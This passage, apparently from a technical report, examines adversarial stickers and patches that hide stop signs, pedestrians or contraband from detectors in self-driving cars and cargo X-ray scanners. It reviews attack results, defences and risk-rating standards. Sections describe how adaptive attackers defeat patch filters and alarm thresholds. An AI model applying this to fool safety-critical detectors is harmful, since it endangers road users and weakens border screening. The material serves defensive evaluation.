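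These measures allow success to vary with distance, but they multiply the probabilities as if the car's chances were independent, so they probably underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often appearing attacks do. The team applied SysHA to recorded results for all three hiding attacks on stop signs, averaging over three road speeds and a range of values for t.

| Attack | Frames fooled, network used in the design | SysHA | Frames fooled, six other networks | SysHA |
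|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average SysHA on the six other networks was 12.6 per cent, which is much closer to the 6.67 per cent measured on cars than the published average of 51.6 per cent. Taking memory into account can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the network used in the design, SIB's appearing attack fooled about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but the appearing attack had a SysAA of 87.6 per cent, while the hiding attack had a SysHA of 45.1 per cent.

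The researchers did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so this advantage remains a prediction. They also did not establish what happens when a car misreads one sign as another, as in the Harman test. That would depend on whether the car's software keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one.

Memory does not explain all the results on the cars. C1 resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition without such memory, while the only car the attacks fooled, C2, has it. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes must account for much of the result, and the team describes memory only as a potential major factor.

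The low test speed may also have protected the cars. At 8 km/h, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 48 km/h. If the car had one independent chance per second to detect the object, and the attack blocked each detection with 90 per cent probability, the object would stay hidden on about 9 per cent of approaches at 8 km/h and 68 per cent at 48 km/h. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work better at normal road speeds.

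### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a simulator to test whether a car would drive through a junction, which the display test does not show. The simulated car used a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affected what it saw next.

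The researchers printed altered stop signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They calculated how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then randomly deleted detections in the simulator to match these rates. They tested five pairings of an attack and a detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed.

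None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at speeds where it stopped reliably for an unaltered one. Most worked best at long distances, before the car had to react. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under the SIB attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop.

Some of the published success rates also include errors that would have happened without an attack. With RP2, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames on average across the nine distance ranges. But its average miss rate without an attack, calculated from the study's figures, was about 66 per cent, and it could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres.

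Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which missing the sign would affect whether the car could stop. They had full access to the detectors. The table shows how often the car passed the stop line in the simulator. A dash means the study gives no result because the car did not stop reliably for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Violations, original attack | Redesigned, 40 km/h | Redesigned, 48 km/h | Redesigned, 56 km/h |
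|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average share of missed frames rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the average violation rate rose from zero to about 72 per cent. At the speed that gave the 10 per cent result, violations occurred only after a further change to the pattern. A modest increase in missed frames can therefore make a harmless attack dangerous if the additional misses occur at the right distances.

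The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 did not have to hide the sign for the whole approach. The detector found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres away, but a car travelling at 56 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If it started braking 10 metres before the line, it would cross at about 40 km/h. The display test on the four cars would have counted this attack as a failure, because the display would have shown the sign before the car passed it. SysHA has the same limitation, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the car will stop.

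The original attacks' zero violation rate also depends on how hard the car brakes and how long its tracker retains an object. In a further test at 56 km/h with YOLOv5, the original FTE attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. The gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 metres to about 36, and this attack worked much better at the longer range. The redesigned attack succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of runs at 6 m/s².

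An unmodified, published attack on pedestrian detection changed the car's behaviour. In simulation, the car hit a pedestrian wearing the adversarial T-shirt in an average of 47 per cent of runs, across three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned T-shirt raised this to 82 per cent. The researchers give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so the detectors' normal limits may have caused some of these collisions. Even so, the finding that existing attacks had no effect on driving applies to the stop-sign tests, not to hiding attacks in general.

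Deleting detections at random probably made the simulated car safer than a real one. Suppose a tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row. If the detector has a 50 per cent chance of missing each frame, independently of the others, it misses a given six in a row only 1.6 per cent of the time. If real misses come in long runs, as the similarity between consecutive frames suggests, the tracker will lose the sign more often. On the other hand, the simulated car did not have the lasting sign memory found in C2, C3 and C4.

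### Driving agents that overruled their networks

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three open-source driving agents written by other researchers. A driving agent is all the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. The team took the agents from the public leaderboard of the driving simulator CARLA and left their code unchanged. The team had full access to the networks that processed the camera images but not to the rest of each agent.

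The researchers placed patches in the simulated street to make the car either stop or leave its lane.

| Agent | Attack meant to stop the car | Attack meant to steer it off course |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Failed |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Failed |
| Rails | Car stopped | Not tested |

The stopping attack prevented all three agents from completing their route. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, so an unfamiliar object on the road does not by itself explain the result.

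The steering patches did fool the networks. On a straight road, TCP's network predicted a path to the left, towards oncoming traffic, but the agent did not steer that way. Both TCP and NEAT compare the direction of the network's path with the direction of the next GPS point on the planned route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead.

Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP to check that it had protected the car, and the same patches then made the car leave its lane. They also calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

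NEAT still followed the road despite the patch when the researchers switched off its GPS rule. They attribute this to NEAT's PID controller, which turns the planned path into steering and speed commands and can smooth out errors. But the car did leave its lane when they switched off the rule and replaced the network's prediction with a constant false direction, which was a larger and more persistent error than the patch caused.

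The GPS rule helps with steering because the route independently indicates where the car should go. The route does not show whether something is blocking the road, so it cannot show that a command to stop is wrong. An agent that ignored such commands whenever the route looked clear would also drive into real obstacles.

These tests used one simulated town and two locations, and none of the agents used LiDAR. The researchers also turned off realistic lighting on the patches, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors. The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and the researchers know of no deployed vehicle that uses them. The results suggest which parts of a driving system can correct a network's error, but they don't measure how often cars on the road would fail.

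### How much protection does this give?

The low success rate on the four cars is good evidence that someone who copies a published hiding attack will probably fail against a car chosen at random. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who designs a pattern for a particular car. None of the three attacks accounted for the cars' memory, and the 2023 simulations show how much an attack can improve when its designers consider the whole vehicle. But those designers had full access to the detector, which an outsider would not normally have.

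C2 shows that keeping a network secret is not enough to protect it. RP2 had succeeded on only 18.9 per cent of attempts against other research networks, yet the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that its network may be older than current research models. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

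The average success rate also understates what a patient attacker could do. He needs only one pattern that works on his target, and he can buy or rent the same model to test designs in private. If each new design had an independent 6.67 per cent chance of working, 20 designs would give him a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. The real chance would vary greatly from car to car, since both successes came from a single function of C2 and the other functions might resist all 20. Morgulis and colleagues have already run such a search on a large scale, screening 1,500 designs.

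Self-driving cars also have to cope with stop signs that are missing for ordinary reasons. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack a sign they should have. A car that can cross such a junction safely without detecting a sign is also better protected against adversarial stickers.

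## Which defences help, and by how much?

Published defences can make attacks on a detector fail more often, but none stops every attack. In one of the best recent results, a defence cut the share of images in which an attack on stop signs succeeded from 73 to about 20 per cent. Formal guarantees exist only for patches of limited size, and they cover less than a quarter of objects when the patch lies on the object. A separate sensor in a car, or an officer who opens containers at random, can still work when an attack has fooled the network.

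### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers look for the weights θ that give the smallest average loss when every training image has undergone its worst permitted change δ:

min E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the worst change to each batch of images, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual, but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

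*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench attacks every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, and records the share of images it still classifies correctly. The table gives averages, and its last column compares each model with an ordinary network of the same design or the closest match.

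| Image collection | Largest change per pixel | Models | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on normal images | Loss on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 75.3 per cent of images right under attack, while the ordinary network that Crawford and colleagues attacked with the same limit got only 0.7 per cent right. Without an attack, the robust model gets 93.6 per cent right, so the attack still overturns about one in five of its correct answers. The model also makes about 13 times as many errors on normal images as the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5 per cent right.

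More data and larger networks help up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90 per cent, partly because some attacked images also fooled people. No training method should be expected to recover the original label of such an image.

These scores apply only to small changes spread over the whole image. A sticker exceeds the limit of 8 steps because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Liu and colleagues found that training on PGD's pixel changes gave no protection against objects added to a bag.

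### Adversarial training for detectors

Detectors have gained less from adversarial training. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that two training methods for detectors, MTD and CWAT, reduced accuracy. A third method, RobustDet, adjusts the network's weights according to whether an image looks attacked. It had a higher mean average precision than the other two on both normal and attacked images, but attacks still lowered its score. In *IPG* (2025), even a detector trained on half normal and half patched images did somewhat worse on normal images from the COCO collection.

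Training a detector on one kind of attack may not protect it against others. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, misclassified it or placed its box badly. The training cut the success rate of three conventional patch attacks on stop signs from 70–85 per cent to 15–19 per cent. It gave little or no protection against patches on people, which succeeded 65–68 per cent of the time, compared with 59–69 per cent against the ordinary detector. Patches on cars still succeeded in 50–61 per cent of images.

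A carmaker would therefore have to anticipate both the objects attackers might target and the form of the attack. Adversarial training is still worth considering for a known threat because it adds no delay on the road, though in this test it lowered the detector's mAP on normal images from 56.2 to 53.9.

### A guarantee against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a particular object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a defence against attacks that use a single patch to hide an object from a detector. It does not require knowledge of the patch's size, shape or position.

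The software first draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blacked out, which gives 120 copies. An ordinary detector then processes the original image and all the copies.

Suppose a patch is on the left of the image and a pedestrian is on the right. Blacking out everything to the left of a vertical line between them produces a copy that shows the pedestrian without the patch. The remaining pixels are the same as they would be without the attack, so the patch cannot affect what the detector finds there. The software has no way to identify the clean copies, so it collects boxes from all of them.

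It then has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker delete the correct box. It drops a box from a masked copy only if a box from the original image covers more than 60 per cent of it. Suppose the pedestrian fills 100 square units and a clean copy yields a box that covers 50 of them and nothing else. Any box that replaces it must cover more than 30 of those units, so the software still reports something where the pedestrian is. In general, the replacement covers more than this share of the object:

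(0.6·|m| − |m outside g|) / |g|

where |m| is the area of the box from the clean copy, |m outside g| is the part of that box beyond the object, and |g| is the area of the object.

Xiang and colleagues measured the protection by checking every permitted patch position for each object in two public photo collections, VOC and COCO. The patch was a square covering 1 per cent of the image, or 64 by 64 pixels in a 640 by 640 image. The table gives the percentage of objects that no such patch could hide, for two detectors, YOLOR and a version of Mask R-CNN.

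| Position of the patch | YOLOR, VOC | Mask R-CNN, VOC | YOLOR, COCO | Mask R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch (ordinary recall) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Far from the object | 58.9 | 68.0 | 41.5 | 34.9 |
| Close to the object | 46.7 | 55.2 | 28.8 | 24.8 |
| On the object | 18.0 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 11.7 |

The guarantee is weakest when the patch is on the object, as in most of the stop-sign attacks and the adversarial T-shirt. In a small test with two patches of half the size, the share of protected objects fell to 5.1 per cent when the patches could lie on the object. These percentages are minimums, because the proof allows for patterns that no printer could reproduce, and a real patch may also fail on many objects the guarantee doesn't cover.

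The proof also counts an object as found if the software reports any part of it with the right class. A planner might brake for a box around a pedestrian's legs, but a box around a small part of a lorry could give it the wrong distance. The guarantee does not cover appearing attacks. Because the software keeps boxes from many copies, a patch that creates a false object in one copy may cause a false alarm.

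The method lowered average precision on normal images by only about 1 point, but it is slow. Wu and colleagues measured a running time 96.6 times that of the plain detector. On their embedded computer, that would be about 1.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. The delay matters less for cargo screening, because a container can wait a second or two, but nobody appears to have tested the method on cargo scans.

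An earlier defence, *DetectorGuard* (2021), is certified either to detect part of the object or to raise an alert. It takes only about twice as long to run as a plain detector. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it protected about half as many objects on VOC and raised false alerts on 3.6 to 5.2 per cent of normal images. At 30 frames a second, even the lower rate would produce about one false alert a second, so a car could not brake for every alert.

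### Filters that look for the patch

Many defences try to find and remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such filters on images of people carrying patches, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Without a filter, average precision for detecting people was 30.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and two others, PAD and NAPGuard, came within a point of that. The weakest raised it to about 56.

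NutNet learns what normal image regions look like and blocks regions that it cannot reproduce well. It took about 71 milliseconds per image, roughly the length of two frames at 30 frames a second. PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for driving. Both defences did worse than their averages on the most damaging combination of attack and detector, where NutNet's result was 55.8 and PAD's was 41.0.

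A filter's accuracy at finding patches was a poor measure of how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. Covering most of a patch may be enough to break its effect, while a filter that also covers part of the person can hide features the detector uses to recognise them.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The filters' average precision was 30 to 50 per cent lower when the patch roughly faced the camera than at other angles. A pedestrian in front of a car or a sign beside its lane often faces the car's camera this way.

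### Why many defences failed against attackers who knew about them

The nine filters were tested against patches designed to fool the detector alone. An adaptive attacker designs the patch to get past the defence as well. If g is the filter and f is the detector's score for the object, the attacker chooses the pattern that minimises f(g(x′)) instead of f(x′). Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past existing defences to a substantial degree. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those that rely on properties common to all patches.

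An attacker may need to change little to defeat local gradient smoothing (LGS), which blurs regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many patches. Wu and colleagues designed a smooth patch for stop signs that has few such regions. It was weaker than an ordinary patch against the undefended detector, but LGS slightly raised its success rate, from 37.5 to 41.4 per cent of images.

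Some defences only appear to work because they interfere with the attack software. Rounding pixel values, for example, turns a smooth response into steps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere on a step, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network's errors remain, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by using an attack that needs no gradient. An attacker can also get around a defence that makes random choices by averaging over many of them, as Athalye and colleagues did for changes in lighting and angle.

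If a defence raises an alarm when it recognises an attack, the attacker needs a pattern that hides the object and also keeps the suspicion score below the alarm threshold. He therefore minimises a weighted sum of the object's detection score and the suspicion score. This may force him to accept a weaker pattern, but testers can measure that benefit only by running the same attack.

In a sound evaluation, therefore, testers design a new attack for the defence, using full knowledge of it except for secrets the operator can really keep. They should check that the attack is working properly. More steps or more information should not make it less successful, and it should succeed almost every time if it may change every pixel without limit. Testers should also report misses and false alarms on normal images, because a filter could remove many patches simply by blacking out half the scene. Xiang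 and colleagues note that adaptive attackers broke many earlier patch defences for classifiers. A certified guarantee avoids this problem because the proof covers every attack within its limits, including ones nobody has invented yet.

### Detectors that change with every frame

An attacker can tune a patch to a detector only if he knows which detector will see it. Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, generates new ones from random numbers for every frame. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns the random numbers into small changes to the original detector's weights:

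W′ = W + BA

W is a grid of weights, and B and A are two narrow grids whose product has the same size as W. For a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the hypernetwork produces 8,000 numbers instead of a million, because the narrow side of B and A is 4. This reduced the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

When only the weights were changed, a patch that fooled the original detector in 72.8 per cent of images still fooled the new one in 61.3 per cent. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels inside small blocks of the image, in a different order for each new detector, and trains the detectors on the shuffled images. With both measures, the patch succeeded in 19.5 per cent of images.

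Reporting everything the ten detectors find would raise many false alarms. AdROD-I, the continuous mode, therefore keeps confident detections and a few uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most. It keeps the uncertain ones because an attack tends to hide a real object from some detectors and not others, whereas the detectors are more likely to agree about an ordinary false alarm. AdROD-II, the on-demand mode, runs only the original detector until a tracked object abruptly vanishes for three frames, then starts generating new detectors.

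The table shows the percentage of images on which attacks succeeded when the attacker had designed the patch for the undefended detector. SysAdv is the stop-sign attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned to account for the whole vehicle. SAC is a filter that searches images for patches and fills them in.

| Attack | No defence | LGS | SAC | ObjectSeeker | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
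| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 75.9 | 21.8 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.1 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 28.7 | 15.3 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 52.4 | 17.2 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 91.3 | 24.7 |

SAC works well on square patches with fine patterns but did not help with the stop signs. ObjectSeeker's poor results are consistent with its guarantee, because these patches lie on the object and Wu and colleagues count a badly placed box as a success for the attacker. AdROD-I did well in every row without training on any attack. Its mAP on normal images was 54.1, compared with 56.2 for the plain detector.

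Wu and colleagues then tested attackers who knew more. The strongest attack used the hypernetwork to generate practice detectors and succeeded on 25.7 per cent of images, up from 19.5 per cent. Another attack, which also tried to make the detectors agree, did no better.

These results are encouraging but probably understate what a skilled attacker could do. When the researchers gave the attack ten practice detectors instead of two, its success rate fell from 25.7 to 15.3 per cent. An attacker with more information could still use the original patch, which succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time, so the drop suggests that the attack software's search for a good pattern worked poorly. A better search method might find one. The team that built the defence also designed these adaptive attacks, and no one else appears to have published a test of AdROD against an adaptive attacker.

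Physical tests gave mixed results. In one, a printed patch on a stop sign fooled AdROD-I in 2.5 per cent of frames and AdROD-II in 5.8 per cent as a camera approached from 20 metres. In a security challenge, another party filmed signs from a vehicle at 20 km/h, using a wider lens that made the signs look smaller. Two patches that fooled the plain detector in 76 and 72 per cent of frames fooled AdROD-I in 31 and 22 per cent, and both fooled AdROD-II in about 34 per cent.

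The researchers also simulated a car that had to stop at an altered sign. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive, so it could tolerate some missed detections. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed one, but AdROD-I missed none. The plain detector missed more than half of its stops at that speed in one lighting condition, and more than a tenth even in the condition that weakened the patch most.

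AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long as the plain detector and ran at only 5.4 frames a second on the embedded computer. AdROD-II runs at almost full speed until a detected object disappears, and it averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack. But it can protect only objects that the detector has already found, and it needs video, so it could not work on a single X-ray scan. Neither version defends against false objects.

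### When one object defeats two checks

A car or an inspection post can also add a second check that does not use the same network. As with a camera and a LiDAR, two checks that each miss 10 per cent of threats miss only 1 per cent together if their errors are independent. If a single object defeats both, they may still miss up to 10 per cent. For cases in between, with miss rate p and correlation ρ between the errors,

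P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 per cent, almost four times the figure for independent checks.

Testers can estimate ρ from ordinary threats, but the estimate may not hold under attack. Two sensors may almost never fail together in a year of normal driving because nobody has put an object designed to defeat both in front of them. Asking what an attacker would have to change to defeat each check is therefore more useful. Two networks that read the same camera image are a weak combination because one sticker can affect both. Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor among the overlooked problems in their field.

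### Other protection for a car

Radar measures speed directly, and a printed pattern cannot change that measurement. But if the software always relies on the camera to classify objects, neither radar nor LiDAR can correct a misclassification.

Checks over time rely on the fact that real objects do not suddenly vanish. If a pedestrian 15 metres ahead disappears between frames and nothing has passed in front of her, the software should assume for a while that she is still there. The cars that store a sign's position until they have passed it already do something similar. These checks do not help if the attack hides the object from the moment it comes into view, and the same memory may help an attacker who creates a false object.

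A sticker on a sign cannot alter a car's stored map. If a sign seems to read 80 but the map gives a limit of 30, the car can keep to 30, and it can prepare to stop at a junction where the map shows a stop sign. But maps do not show pedestrians, and they can be out of date at roadworks, where Waymo's cars have had trouble. A planner that ignored every sign missing from the map would drive past temporary closures.

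When the sources disagree, slowing down gives the car more time to resolve the conflict. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the software can lose track of her for 0.45 seconds before it is too late to stop. At 30 km/h, it can lose track of her for 1.8 seconds. AdROD-II issues a warning when it cannot recover a lost object, and a planner could respond by slowing the car.

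If a car slows down too readily, an attacker could use a poster to hold up traffic or cause a rear-end collision, as phantom braking can. When the evidence is weak, slowing moderately is safer than an emergency stop, and developers can limit hard braking to cases where a second sensor supports it.

### Other protection for cargo

A second X-ray view from another angle makes an attack harder. A second beam energy helps less, because both images are taken from the same angle and show the same outline for an added object. Comparing the two energies can still reveal a material that does not belong in the load, such as dense metal among clothes, but this is less reliable in cargo scans.

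Hossain and colleagues describe CRaFT-XDet, their detector for dual-energy baggage scans, as robust, but they report no test against an adversarial attack. They trained it on images with added blur, noise and randomly hidden regions, which is weak evidence that it resists deliberate changes.

CRaFT-XDet approximates its two energy inputs from the scanner's colour image instead of using real measurements at each energy, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. The low-energy input comes from the red and green channels, and the high-energy input comes from the blue channel. An object that changes the colour image can therefore affect both inputs. Hossain and colleagues also tested the system on unfamiliar image collections without retraining it, and recall fell from 88 per cent on the original collection to 84 and 80 per cent on two others. Those results are useful for an agency that buys a new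 scanner, but they don't measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

Comparing the scan with the manifest limits what an attacker can add. A few odd plastic shapes might go unnoticed in a mixed load of household goods but would stand out in a container of identical boxes. The comparison is a separate check only if it does not rely on the network's list of objects, because an attack that misleads the network may make that list wrong too. A truthful manifest also will not expose a dangerous purchase, as the batteries and propellers in Beirut showed.

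Agencies can measure how well officers and networks detect threats by using software to plant stored images of threats in ordinary scans. With 400 planted threats and a true detection rate of 90 per cent, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 80 per cent would be obvious. If one container in 10,000 holds a real threat, an agency would have to scan about four million containers to encounter 400 real threats. Planted images also give officers something to find, which may help them stay alert.

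Ordinary planted images do not reveal whether the network is vulnerable to attack, because they are not designed to fool it. Testers would have to insert threats alongside objects designed to fool the network the agency uses, and scan some real test loads to check that the simulated images are realistic.

Human review helps most when officers check images that the network has cleared, because they may well recognise a gun that it missed. But checking a small sample adds little. If an attack has cut the network's detection rate to 30 per cent, and officers examine a random tenth of the cleared images and find half of the threats in them, the combined detection rate rises only to 33.5 per cent.

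### Opening containers at random

No arrangement of the load can influence a random draw. If officers open a share r of the containers that the network clears, and an opening finds a hidden threat with probability q, the combined detection rate is

1 − (1 − D)(1 − r·q)

where D is the network's own rate. If an attack reduces D to zero, the formula leaves r·q. Opening 1 per cent of cleared containers then catches 1 per cent of the threats, provided that every opening finds what is there.

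If officers have a 1 per cent chance of catching each shipment, random opening would offer little protection against a single bomb. It would work better against a smuggler who sends many loads. Officers would catch at least one of 50 shipments about 39 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 about 63 per cent.

Opening cleared containers at random can also reveal that the network has stopped working properly, which counting alarms cannot. In the earlier example with one threat in 10,000 containers, one in 94,000 cleared containers held a threat when the network detected 90 per cent of threats, and one in 13,400 did when it detected 30 per cent. Officers who opened 130,000 cleared lorries a year, equal to 1 per cent of the commercial vehicles that entered the United States by land in 2024, would expect to find 1.4 threats at the higher detection rate and 9.7 at the lower. They would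 find five or more in about one year in 75 at the higher rate, and in about 96 years out of 100 at the lower.

This works only if so many smugglers use the attack that the overall detection rate changes, and it is expensive. The 130,000 openings would be more than eight times the number of commercial vehicles that officers referred for further inspection that year based on scans taken before the booths. A smaller programme would need several years to show the same change. A computer should choose what to open at the last moment, so that neither a smuggler nor a corrupt official can predict or alter the choice.

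The result also depends on how thoroughly officers search, as the first search of the East Midlands parcel showed. If officers find only half of the threats hidden in the containers they open, a programme that opens 1 per cent of cleared containers catches 0.5 per cent of the threats the network misses.

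## How is the risk rated, and what do the rules require?

Carmakers can rate the risk of an adversarial attack using two analyses, one designed for accidents and one for deliberate threats. Both depend heavily on the engineers' judgement. The standards and laws for automated cars mostly require companies to manage such risks and document how they do it, without limiting how often an attack may succeed. The EU AI Act's duty to address adversarial examples does not apply directly to type-approved cars and probably does not apply to software that only scans goods.

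### Rating an accident

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, uses a method called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and consider each malfunction in different driving situations. They then give each combination three ratings, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes:

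- Severity is the harm that could result, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability is whether an average driver could avoid the harm, with C3 as the worst rating.

If none of the three ratings is zero, their sum determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development work must be. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

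In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied this method to networks that process a car's camera images. They rated the controllability of an adversarial attack as C3, because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on.

The exposure rating is harder to settle because it depends on how engineers define the situation. Suppose a Level 4 car fails to detect a vehicle ahead and hits it at speed. People could die (S3), nobody can intervene (C3), and cars drive behind other vehicles all the time (E4), so the sum is 10 and the level is D. But engineers could define the situation more narrowly, as driving behind a vehicle that carries an adversarial sticker, and rate exposure as E1 or E0. The same crash would then get level A or no level.

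The narrow definition would be reasonable for a rare accident but not for an attack, because an attacker chooses when the situation occurs. Suppose a car's software fails to detect a stopped lorry on one approach in a million, but on one approach in two if the lorry has a particular pattern on its back. If that pattern appears by chance on one lorry in ten million, it raises the overall failure rate by only 5 per cent, and engineers could sensibly ignore it. But someone who sticks the pattern on a lorry gives every approaching car a 50 per cent chance of failing to detect it.

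Choosing the broad definition does not solve the problem either. Level D requires very careful design, checking and testing, which helps against faults in hardware and code. But a network that meets these requirements can still have adversarial examples, because they come from what it learned and not from a fault in the usual sense.

### A sticker that looks like empty road

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, replaces exposure with the feasibility of an attack. In its method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers identify what needs protecting and describe how someone could compromise it. They then rate the attack's impact and feasibility, combine the two ratings into a risk level and decide what to do about the risk.

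In one case that Pavlitska and colleagues analyze, the asset is the perception software's output, which the planner relies on. An attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the network classifies the vehicle as empty road.

| Step | Rating or decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | High | The car could crash |
| Feasibility | Medium | The attacker must get physically close |
| Risk | High | High impact with medium feasibility |
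| Treatment | Reduce the risk | Make the network more robust to physical attacks, including by adversarial training |

The feasibility rating accounts for physical access but not for how hard it is to find a sticker that works. Published attacks on sign recognition mostly failed on the four production cars, so there is reason to rate feasibility lower for an attacker who copies a published design. But the rating can rise quickly, because once someone finds a pattern that works on a popular car model, anyone with the file needs only a printer. A company therefore has to repeat the analysis when new attacks appear, even if the car has not changed.

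Other ratings in the study are also debatable. It rates the feasibility of adding manipulated images to the training data as high, on the grounds that this is easy. That may be true of images collected from the internet, but it should be much harder with recordings from a carmaker's own test fleet. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a wider panel of experts.

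The recommended treatment may not reduce the risk much. When Wu and colleagues trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, patches on cars still worked in at least half of the images. Engineers would need to test the retrained network with a new attack on the same kind of object before lowering the risk rating.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475 will give more detailed guidance on feasibility. It covers cybersecurity assurance levels and "targeted attack feasibility", and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (October 2026), a guide to TARA, lists it as still awaiting publication.

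### What the industry standards cover

Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or a contract requires them.

| Standard | Current edition | Subject | Deliberate attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | Left to security standards |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity of vehicle electronics | Covered by general threat analysis |
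| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Systems that work as designed but not well enough | Left to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | The safety argument for autonomous vehicles | Names adversarial weaknesses, and the maker must justify its safety claims |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Covers robustness and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data |

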